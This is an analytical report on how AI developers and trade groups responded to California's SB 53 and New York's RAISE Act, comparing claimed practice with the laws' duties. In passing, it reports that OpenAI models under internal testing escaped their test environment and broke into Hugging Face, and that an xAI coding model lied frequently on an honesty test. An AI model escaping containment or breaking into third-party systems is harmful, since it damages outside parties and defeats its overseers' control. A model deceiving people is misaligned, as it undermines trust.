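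Some of the confusion comes from the vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI openly opposed. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener that the bill would slow progress and that the federal government should handle AI regulation. Lehane's letter to Newsom is better evidence of OpenAI's position on SB 53 than the later descriptions. Lehane did not ask for a veto, but he asked for a rule that would have excused OpenAI from the bill's duties because of commitments it had already announced. That amounted to opposing most of what the bill would have required of OpenAI, although the company never described it that way.

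New York's law gave OpenAI the consistency it wanted in a different way. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reported that technology lobbyists had negotiated changes to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, arguing that state bills should be uniform. OpenAI, like Anthropic, welcomed that similarity at the signing, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI already met the laws' requirements.

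OpenAI came closer to claiming compliance in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused it of breaking SB 53 with its latest model release. The company disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). SB 53 was in force by then, so OpenAI was defending its conduct under a binding law rather than claiming it had met the requirements before they existed.

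By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had turned its argument for consistency into a strategy that it called "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt for the whole country. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed the elements that states should share:

- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments and public disclosure of their results;
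- reports of serious safety incidents;
- independent audits.

The last item is a real change for the company, which had sought relief from SB 53 when the bill still included audits. Lehane now counted audits among the essentials and praised Illinois for requiring independent verification. As in 2025, he wanted the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. He also warned of "policy creep" if states added much beyond the shared elements.

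### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add to SB 53. In a LinkedIn post, its global affairs team called for "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

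The request came after models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily. SB 53 defines a reportable incident so narrowly that it can exclude a serious break-in that hurts nobody.

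OpenAI was in effect conceding that a developer could meet every duty in SB 53 and still never have to tell the state about an event of this kind. A year after arguing that the state's requirements largely duplicated others, it was arguing that they left out something important. Striking new facts like these can justify a change of mind, but the request is hard to reconcile with the idea that existing commitments had already dealt with the problem.

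Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed the specific proposal, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. But he found OpenAI's line about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved at the time. The Next Web also reported a more cynical reading from Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. The episode probably did help OpenAI's image, but the gap in the law is still real.

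On 9 September, Lehane (2026) repeated the claim of support, writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This is true from the signing of SB 53 onward, but misleading for the months when legislators were still deciding what SB 53 would contain. In the same post he endorsed four more California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them.

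He also expanded the August request. He wrote that companies should have to promptly notify an organization in writing when their models, during development or evaluation, bypass its security without authorization and materially access, alter or destroy its protected systems or confidential information. None of the four bills he endorsed, as he described them, would require this notice. They deal with independent assessors, AI auditors, young people's use of companion chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic genes.

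Lehane's argument had by this point come to resemble Anthropic's, in that each company had adopted a practice and then asked the state to require it of everyone. He listed monitoring that OpenAI had introduced, including expanded checks on models during training and evaluations that involve tools, and said the law should require developers to monitor for misaligned behavior. But OpenAI had only recently strengthened the safeguards he described, while Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalize practices it had followed for some time. Lehane was also franker about the limits of voluntary practice than he had been in 2025. He wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that public standards should replace that system.

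### Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Its article also says that no current model reaches the law's computing threshold, which is wrong and seems inconsistent with that list. Few of these companies publicly supported or opposed the bill while it was pending. The California State Assembly's analysis of 11 September 2025 listed Anthropic as the developer in support, and the industry opposition it listed came from trade groups.

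After the signing, Meta spokesperson Christopher Sgro said that the company "supports balanced AI regulation" and called SB 53 "a positive step in that direction". A company risks little by praising a bill the governor has already signed, so KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* read too much into the statement when it presented it as a sign that other developers had got behind Wiener's effort. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, noted that neither Meta nor OpenAI had openly championed the bill.

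Calling the law "a positive step" is also not a claim to have met it, since a company could say that whether it expected to change a lot or nothing. Meta accepted the White House commitments in 2023, but in September 2025 Transformer wrote that most frontier companies had signed the EU Code and named Meta as the exception. OpenAI's claim that the Code already created similar requirements therefore did not apply to Meta, which would have needed a federal agreement to benefit from Lehane's proposal.

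Google does not appear to have said publicly that it already met the requirements of either law, though Anthropic and Wiener's office named it among the companies with similar practices or commitments.

Google did comment on SB 1047. After the 2024 veto, its spokesperson, Jenn Crider, joined "many small and larger developers in thanking Governor Newsom", according to *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*, a copy of a report by The Verge. The same report describes the Chamber of Progress as representing Google, Amazon and Meta. That trade group later opposed SB 53, but its position can differ from any one member's, including Google's.

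There is even less evidence of what Microsoft, Amazon and xAI said. Nolan's, KQED's and Lima-Strong's accounts of the SB 53 signing don't quote any of them, or Google, though the companies may have commented in a hearing, a letter or a compliance document. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the EU Code, as the RAISE Act's sponsors pointed out in August 2025, so they could have made OpenAI's argument. It is unclear whether either did, or what xAI's view of the two laws is.

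### Developers' statements side by side

| Speaker | Date | Bill or law | Words used | Kind of claim | Stance at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, quoted in *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom* | September 2024 | SB 1047, after the veto | "thanking Governor Newsom" | None about its own practice | Welcomed the veto |
| Clark, Anthropic | June 2025 | RAISE as passed | "some concerns" | None; found definitions unclear | Critical, but did not call for a veto |
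| Lehane, OpenAI | 11 August 2025 | SB 53 with audits, not named | "requirements similar to many being contemplated" | Another commitment is similar and should count | Not endorsed; sought deemed compliance |
| Anthropic | 8 September 2025 | SB 53 as narrowed | "practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" | Existing practice, its own and others' | Endorsed |
| Amodei, Anthropic, to KQED | September 2025 | SB 53 as narrowed | "Anthropic actually already does" | Existing practice in testing and disclosure | Endorsed |
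| OpenAI, quoted by Nolan | September 2025 | SB 53 as signed | "a critical path toward harmonization" | Approval of the link to federal rules | Not endorsed before signing; welcomed afterward |
| Meta, quoted by KQED | September 2025 | SB 53 as signed | "a positive step in that direction" | General approval | Not endorsed before signing; welcomed afterward |
| Anthropic | 19 December 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | "an evolution of practices" | Much of its framework built on earlier practice | Supportive |
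| Heck, Anthropic | December 2025 | RAISE, with changes agreed | "should inspire Congress to build on them" | None about its own practice | Supportive |
| OpenAI, reported by Andrews | December 2025 | RAISE, with changes agreed | Paraphrase: similar laws in two large states are helpful | Approval of consistency | Supportive |
| OpenAI, reported by Nolan | February 2026 | SB 53 in force | Paraphrase: disputes that it broke the law | Denial of a violation | Already on record welcoming the law |
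| Lehane, OpenAI | 15 July 2026 | SB 53, amended RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 | "a de facto national standard" | States should share the same core duties | Supportive, with audits included |
| OpenAI, quoted by Engadget | 21 August 2026 | SB 53 in force | "be amended to expand safeguards" | The law leaves out risks during development | Supportive; wanted more |
| Lehane, OpenAI | 9 September 2026 | SB 53 and amended RAISE | "has supported" | Past support for the laws, and new monitoring of its own | Supportive; wanted more |

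## Why companies and trade groups opposed requirements that developers said they met

Most of the public opposition to SB 53 and the RAISE Act came from trade groups and investors, which speak for many companies besides the frontier developers. Developers that disliked the bills mostly lobbied in private. Only some of the opponents' reasons depend on compliance being expensive.

### Who opposed the bills

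In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed six organizations as opponents of SB 53. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The other four, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the legislature amended it. By 11 September, six days after Wiener narrowed the bill, the committee listed nine opponents, adding the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, so the longer list doesn't prove that opposition grew after the bill was narrowed. Neither list included a frontier developer.

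After SB 53 passed, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress asked Newsom to veto it (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*). CCIA had previously asked only for amendments.

| Organization | SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed, then urged a veto | Urged a veto |
| CCIA | Opposed unless amended, then urged a veto | Urged a veto |
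| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet | Opposed unless amended | No position found |
| Consumer Technology Association | Opposed | No position found |
| NetChoice | No position found | Urged a veto |
| AI Alliance | No position found | Opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Criticized it after the signing | Backed a group that campaigned against it |

Several developers belong to these groups. Gizmodo named Amazon, Google and Meta as members of groups such as the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, and Bloomberg Government listed OpenAI and Apple among the Chamber of Progress's partner companies. The AI Alliance includes IBM, Meta and Oracle, according to IAPP. But members can disagree with their group. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told the committee in July that there were "competing viewpoints in industry" on parts of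 SB 53 and asked legislators not to give anyone a competitive advantage.

The developers' own lobbying is harder to reconstruct. Fortune (2025) reported that several AI companies had lobbied against SB 53. Transformer reported hearing that opponents were complaining mostly in Wiener's office rather than in opinion articles. That would explain why *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* describes a "lobbying battle" with OpenAI and Meta but also says that neither had publicly opposed the bill. Apart from Lehane's letter, there is no public record of what either company asked for.

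The evidence for Google is even weaker. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz among companies that had warned against state AI legislation, but they were objecting to state laws in general.

Bores told Transformer that he sent the leading AI companies two drafts of New York's RAISE Act before introducing it, and that some engaged with the details. He said others gave no feedback and later spent money to defeat the bill, and he singled out California venture capital groups.

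### What the opponents spent

CalMatters calculated in *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) that AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million on California politics in 2025. Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying, far more than in any other year since it started lobbying in the state in 2010. Google spent more than $3.5 million, Anthropic more than $200,000 and OpenAI more than $155,000.

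These totals cover everything the companies lobbied on, so they can't show how much any company spent on SB 53 or which side it took. Anthropic supported the bill and outspent OpenAI. Google spent about a third of the $10 million it had spent in 2024, when it was fighting AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism.

The larger sums went into elections. In July 2025, Meta put $20 million into a new California political committee that CalMatters described as supporting candidates who favor fewer AI regulations. Meta said the money would help elect candidates of either party who "support and defend the American tech industry". A second committee, Leading the Future, started with at least $100 million, according to *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* by The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies. The group listed OpenAI among the funders.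 The donors it named included OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, but their donations don't show that the company itself contributed.

A fund for future elections could have worried the legislators who voted on SB 53 in September. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators notice a war chest and wonder what would happen if someone spent it against them. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* treated money of this kind as a "last-ditch counteroffensive" against the bill, but that is hard to accept because the fund could not change who voted on it.

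Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One contract covered recruiting local supporters and organizing online petitions. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that went to Google ads against RAISE, and those ads ran more than six million times. Some of the network's Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

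Gounardes later spoke of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Transformer documented a few hundred thousand dollars in spending by a group with a venture capital backer, though Gounardes may have been counting other groups.

### The bills were stricter when the opposition began

Trade groups could reasonably oppose an early draft that required more than developers were doing. This explains part of the opposition in California, but less than the bill's history might suggest. The letters that the committee quoted in July responded to the 8 July text, which did not require audits and left the size of the fines blank. The committee's amendments added the audit requirement and the $10 million fine later that month, so neither can explain why these groups first opposed SB 53.

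The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made clear in their letter what they wanted in July, and they got much of it.

| Request in July 2025 | Result in the September text |
|---|---|
| Accept model cards in place of a new transparency report | Granted |
| Stop requiring "specific detail" in published protocols | Granted |
| Stop counting contractors as employees | Granted |
| Limit the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered | Granted |
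| Punish false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Partly granted, with an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Allow more flexibility in reporting incidents | Mostly refused; the 15 days remained, but developers could amend a report |
| Base coverage on a model's risk, not its developer's size | Refused |
| Give companies 60 days to correct a violation | Refused |

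The fines in the September text were worse for companies in one respect. The July amendments had divided violations into tiers. A company that broke the law unknowingly, without creating a serious danger, faced a fine of at most $10,000 and could avoid it for a first such violation by correcting the problem within 30 days. The September text dropped the correction period and replaced the tiers with a single maximum of $1 million. This cut the largest possible fine by 90 percent but raised the maximum for a late or incomplete document a hundredfold.

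CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained in September about "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". Fines can reach $1 million, but the amount depends on how serious the violation is, and a court would have little reason to impose the maximum for a clerical mistake.

The strictness of the draft explains more of the opposition in New York, where the bill would have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. The AI Alliance told legislative leaders that developers could not foresee every harmful use of their products, and it predicted that companies would keep advanced models out of the state. This was a serious objection to a bill that would have let a court decide that a release had been unreasonable, but it is much weaker against the amended act, which requires developers to follow and disclose their own procedures.

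### A promise would become enforceable

In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies gave a practical reason why a developer might keep a voluntary promise but not want the state to enforce it. They wrote that a developer should not "become beholden to use specific mitigation techniques" it had published if it later found a better one.

SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes its reasons, so a developer can no longer drop a safeguard quietly, or for reasons it would be embarrassed to publish. The sponsors wanted that result. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that turning voluntary commitments into law would "ensure greater accountability", and Bores told IAPP that companies had behaved in ways that "didn't add up" to their commitments. He added that RAISE held them to "even less than what they promised".

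The legal exposure goes beyond fines. Transformer pointed out that published safety policies could help judges and juries in later lawsuits decide what counts as reasonable care. A more precise framework makes it easier for a plaintiff to show that a company fell short, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Developers with published policies already ran some of this risk before SB 53, but they could reduce it by publishing less.

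The trade groups also objected to new whistleblower rules for one industry. In September they argued that existing law already covered AI employees and that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" were too subjective. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of the law. It would cover a report that a large developer had departed from its framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal. It would not cover an employee who reported a serious public danger while the company was following its framework, but SB 53 does. The trade groups also cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it mainly protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies.

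### Disclosure could expose secrets

The July text required developers to describe "in specific detail" how they protect unreleased model weights. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared this to a bank posting its camera locations and guard routines online. The comparison leaves out the developer's right to redact the document, but the worry was reasonable. Governor Newsom's working group had advised that general information about risks could be public while specific vulnerabilities needed careful handling.

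The final law follows that distinction fairly closely. It requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" security, and the trade groups acknowledged in September that the change in the level of detail was an improvement. They then objected to the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, because they considered a report every three months unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries.

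SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests and restricts them to staff who need to see them. That lowers the risk of a leak but can't eliminate it, since hackers break into government systems. Still, the state receives only a summary, and a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule for sending them.

The Chamber of Progress argued that even explaining a redaction might reveal a business strategy or a weakness. The law also addresses this concern by requiring a developer to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for the secrecy permits.

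### Paperwork might not make anyone safer

The AI Alliance wrote that RAISE would add "layers of busy work" and distract companies from the risk work they were already doing. The Chamber of Progress said SB 53 would make developers plan for hypothetical harms and give less attention to real ones.

The AI Alliance also complained that RAISE set no clear standards for a satisfactory procedure. People who wanted stronger regulation saw a similar weakness in SB 53. Brundage called the California law a step forward, according to Fortune, but said it needed "actual transparency", stronger minimum risk thresholds and technically robust outside evaluations. Independent audits would have provided some of that outside checking, but the committee listed their removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Opponents who call the remaining duties empty are therefore partly criticizing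 the result of changes made to satisfy their own side.

The committee argued for disclosure on the grounds that companies know things the public does not. It cited the working group's comparison with tobacco firms, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. On this view, a transparency report is useful even without a standard, because it puts a company's own findings on record. The watchdog group's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 was an early example of outsiders using such documents. Whatever the complaint's merits, the group needed a published commitment to compare with the company's conduct.

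Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had criticized SB 1047, told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would not make the average American trust AI companies more, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

### Smaller companies might be caught later

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said after the signing that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups" and "entrenching the biggest players". Lima-Strong reported that he also acknowledged that the law made thoughtful allowances for start-ups. The final law's computing and revenue thresholds exempt nearly all start-ups from its main duties, and smaller frontier developers face no fines.

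Other opponents objected that the law left out small developers. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet argued in September that small companies can also build dangerous models, and cited China's DeepSeek as proof. Addressing their objection would have extended the law to the kind of company McCune wanted to protect. Both complaints can be reasons to reject the same threshold only if the aim is to have no threshold.

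McCune's concern is more plausible as a prediction. The July text included a finding that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The committee also expected the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall as training becomes more efficient. But the September amendments made expansion harder by removing the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered. Widening the law now takes another vote of the legislature.

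The spending test in the original RAISE Act threatened well-funded start-ups more immediately. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to be training large models without selling anything. New York mostly solved that problem by switching to the revenue threshold.

### Each state might write different rules

McCune told Reuters that SB 53's "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for states to lead on AI, which would produce "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" (quoted by GovTech). OpenAI made a similar complaint about duplication. A company that already met all of California's requirements could still share this concern, because the expense would come from complying with additional laws in other states.

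The states have largely converged on the main duties since New York aligned its law with California's, and by July 2026 Lehane was calling the California, New York and Illinois laws "a de facto national standard". SB 53 also prevents California's cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models, though people who complain about a patchwork rarely mention this.

The state laws still differ. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not. A developer working in all three states can use one framework as a base, but it needs separate procedures for New York's incident deadline and registration and for Illinois's audits. This adds some legal work, but far less than 50 different state regimes would.

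Technology lobbyists pressed New York to match California's text, so the fear of a patchwork of state laws may have helped bring the two laws closer together.

Congress could settle the matter by preempting the state laws with a federal one. Republicans tried to freeze state AI legislation in 2025 but failed to get the measure into that summer's budget package, and Senator Ted Cruz promised to try again. After SB 53 became law, McCune said recent talks with the House and Senate about a national standard were encouraging. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for a national standard. The opponents were right that states would keep acting without a federal standard, but Congress's failure to pass one is at least as much a cause of that as SB 53.

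### A light law might lead to heavier ones

McCune's warning about precedent also applies to the content of later laws. A company might accept SB 53's requirements as written and still oppose the bill because it expects a legislature that has started regulating to keep adding duties.

Illinois is the best evidence for this theory. California removed the audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025, and within a year Illinois had a law that required audits. In New York, Gounardes introduced a bill to set minimum standards for frameworks less than two months after Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act. A company that opposed SB 53 because it expected stricter requirements to follow would see both as confirmation.

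But Governor Hochul also used SB 53 as a model for weakening New York's RAISE Act after the legislature had passed a version stricter than the California law.

Two California bills from September 2026 give the theory less support than they seem to. SB 813, on independent assessors, and AB 1405, on AI auditors, both appear to extend SB 53. But legislators already wanted auditing rules before SB 53 passed. The committee was discussing AB 1405 in July 2025, two months earlier, so SB 53 can't have prompted it.

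The companies' views also changed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models broke into Hugging Face. Legislators would probably have proposed stricter laws after an event like that even without SB 53. The record supports the prediction that more regulation would follow, but it doesn't show that SB 53 caused it.

### Which objections fit a low cost of compliance

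A developer could meet every duty in SB 53 at almost no expense and still dislike losing the freedom to change its policies quietly. It could also fear conflicting rules in other states or heavier laws later. These objections are consistent with what Anthropic said about existing practice, because they concern future burdens and lost options. Anthropic hoped the law would remove the option to disclose less, and a company that wanted to keep that option had a good reason to oppose the law.

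It is hard to see why the law would burden developers that already wrote frameworks, tested their models and published system cards. The Chamber of Progress called its demands "impractical", but most of the work was the same. The argument about trade secrets is also weak where a company had already published the information. It is stronger for the summaries of internal risks, which developers did not previously have to send to California.

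The complaint that paperwork achieves nothing could be true however much effort the forms take, but the claim that they would pull people away from real safety work holds only if filling them in takes a lot of effort.

Some companies may have faced a burden that the leading developers did not. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies warned of "substantial compliance costs" for developers that would have to assess risks after other people had modified their models. This matters most to companies that release their model weights, because anyone can then alter the model and run it where the developer can't monitor it. The same month, the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", which could be true of some companies while the Chamber's warning was true of others.

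The final law only partly solves the problem of modified models. The deadline for reporting an incident is counted from when the developer discovers it, so a company doesn't break the law by failing to report something it never learned about. But in September the trade groups were still asking for the bill to state clearly that a developer's duties end once an unrelated party has substantially changed its model, and the committee's account of the bill that month doesn't mention such a rule.

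## How closely developers' practice matched the legal requirements

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published a safety framework by September 2025, and several of them usually published a report with a new model. The claim of existing practice is fairly accurate for those two duties. It is weaker for the security of model weights, where companies disclosed little, and false for incident reports, because California had no system for receiving them. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

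### The duties one by one

The table compares the companies' public record at the end of September 2025 with what SB 53 was about to require. The law mostly requires developers to describe what they do, so a company can be marked "done" even if the work it describes is poor. "Not public" means that researchers looked for a disclosure and found none. "Unclear" means that the main studies do not establish whether the company met the requirement at that date.

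METR listed the frameworks that existed, and researchers at SaferAI graded their contents in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Much of the remaining evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether companies had kept their 2023 promises. It used evidence only up to the end of 2024 and did not score xAI, which had not signed the commitments.

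| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Done | Done | Done | Done | Done | METR |
| Describe risk thresholds | Done | Done | Done | Done | Partly done | *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* |
| Publish a report at release | Done | Partly done | Partly done | Unclear | Partly done | Anthropic, on itself; *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, on xAI |
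| Use outside testers | Done | Done | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Wang and colleagues |
| Describe weight security | Partly done | Partly done | Partly done | Not public | Unclear | Wang and colleagues |
| Cover internal use of models | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None for that date |
| Report incidents to a state | Not done | Not done | Not done | Not done | Not done | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
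| Run an anonymous internal channel | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None for that date |

Several of the frameworks were new. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year. Anthropic's claim to have followed its practices for years fits its own record, since its policy dates from 2023, but fits xAI poorly. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI's first draft consisted largely of placeholders and that a more complete version came in August 2025, six months after the company's own deadline. Its author, Gallagher, was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies and is highly critical of the companies.

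SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its risk thresholds, without specifying how exact they must be. In an account of its practices for the OECD, Google described "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model's abilities could heighten the risk of severe harm if the company did nothing. One set deals with misuse and another with deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. xAI gets a "partly done" because it removed its draft's specific capability thresholds from the August version, although it kept a numerical limit on how often a model may lie.

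On outside testing, Wang and colleagues found that, of 16 companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic did adversarial testing that covered every risk named in the White House promise. Both also had testing agreements with what is now CAISI. SB 53 requires less, since a company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

The companies disclosed least about how they protect model weights. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure must be right, because if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7 percent, the average can't exceed 21 percent. An average of 17 percent also implies that Google met one indicator. Companies have good reasons to keep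 some of these details secret, so a zero doesn't mean that a company's security was poor. But SB 53 requires a public description, and most of the signatories had not published one.

Internal use is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, credited Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework. The index recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use "before broad internal use rather than after". It covers evidence up to June 2026, so OpenAI still had work to do five months after SB 53 took effect. Sending California regular summaries of the risks from internal use was new for every developer.

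The index also rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable in quality, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Even a good policy might lack the anonymous channel and monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

### What the scores measure

Researchers have graded these companies in several ways, and the results look contradictory until one sees what each study measured.

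| Company | White House promises kept, end of 2024 | Quality of framework, 2025 | Safety frameworks grade, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | C- |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | D |
| Source | Wang and colleagues | *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Future of Life Institute |

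Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each company's own publications. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Companies scored an average of 53 percent. The scoring was fairly generous, because a company could earn a point for one constructive step even if it also did things that undermined the promise.

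OpenAI had the highest score for keeping its promises but missed five indicators. The researchers found no adequate public report of its flagship model's limitations or appropriate uses, and no sign of a program to detect insider threats. Two of these gaps match duties in SB 53, which requires a transparency report to state a model's intended uses and a framework to cover the theft of weights by insiders. To meet these duties, OpenAI would have had to add to what it had published by the end of 2024.

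The SaferAI researchers applied a much higher standard, grading 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best provision from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored only 54 percent. The researchers called their standard aspirational. A low score is not evidence that a developer breached SB 53, which requires only a description under each of its headings.

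The companies' governance grades are more relevant to the law, because SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. Anthropic scored 49 percent and OpenAI 35 percent, but xAI scored 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12, so the last three probably had the most to add.

The researchers also marked companies down for noncommittal wording. In most of the frameworks, the company wrote that it "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and all 12 frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Such wording matters more now that a developer must comply with its own framework, because it is hard to show that a company broke a promise to consider a pause. A company that has had a framework for years could therefore publish it under SB 53 and take on very few obligations that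 the state can enforce.

The Future of Life Institute had seven reviewers grade the companies on 37 indicators, which covered more than frameworks. They used public material and answers to a company survey, which all five of these developers except xAI returned. The institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, so the panel was not neutral about regulation. Even so, its main finding on frameworks agrees with SaferAI's. The companies had published fuller versions as the American and European deadlines approached, but these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. SB 53 requires neither numerical thresholds nor independent audits, and on decision-making it requires only a description of internal governance, so a company with a poor grade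 can still be fully compliant.

None of these studies can show what a company did in private. A developer would score badly if it had strong safeguards but did not publish them, and it could score well on its framework even if it ignored the commitments it had published.

### Late and missing reports

In 2025, developers released several models without the report that SB 53 now requires at launch. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* pointed out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

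None of this was illegal at the time, and whether it would be today depends on the model. The law covers only models above its computing threshold, and an existing model needs a new report only if the developer has substantially modified it. Each developer largely decides for itself what counts as substantial, and explains in its framework how it does so.

In February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. According to Gallagher, it scored 84.6 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week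 later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

That inference is plausible but unproven. If it is right, Google offered a new model for seven days without the report that SB 53 requires. If Deep Think instead ran on the older model, Google would have to explain why such a large jump in performance was not a substantial modification.

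xAI's trouble with Grok Code Fast 1 was of another kind. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher wrote, xAI released this coding model with a score of 71.9 percent and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 percent, just inside the limit. xAI had published a clear threshold, which is more than most companies had done, and then found a reason not to apply it. Under SB 53 the attorney general could ask a court whether the framework allowed that exception.

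### The documents written for SB 53

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of 19 December 2025 covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

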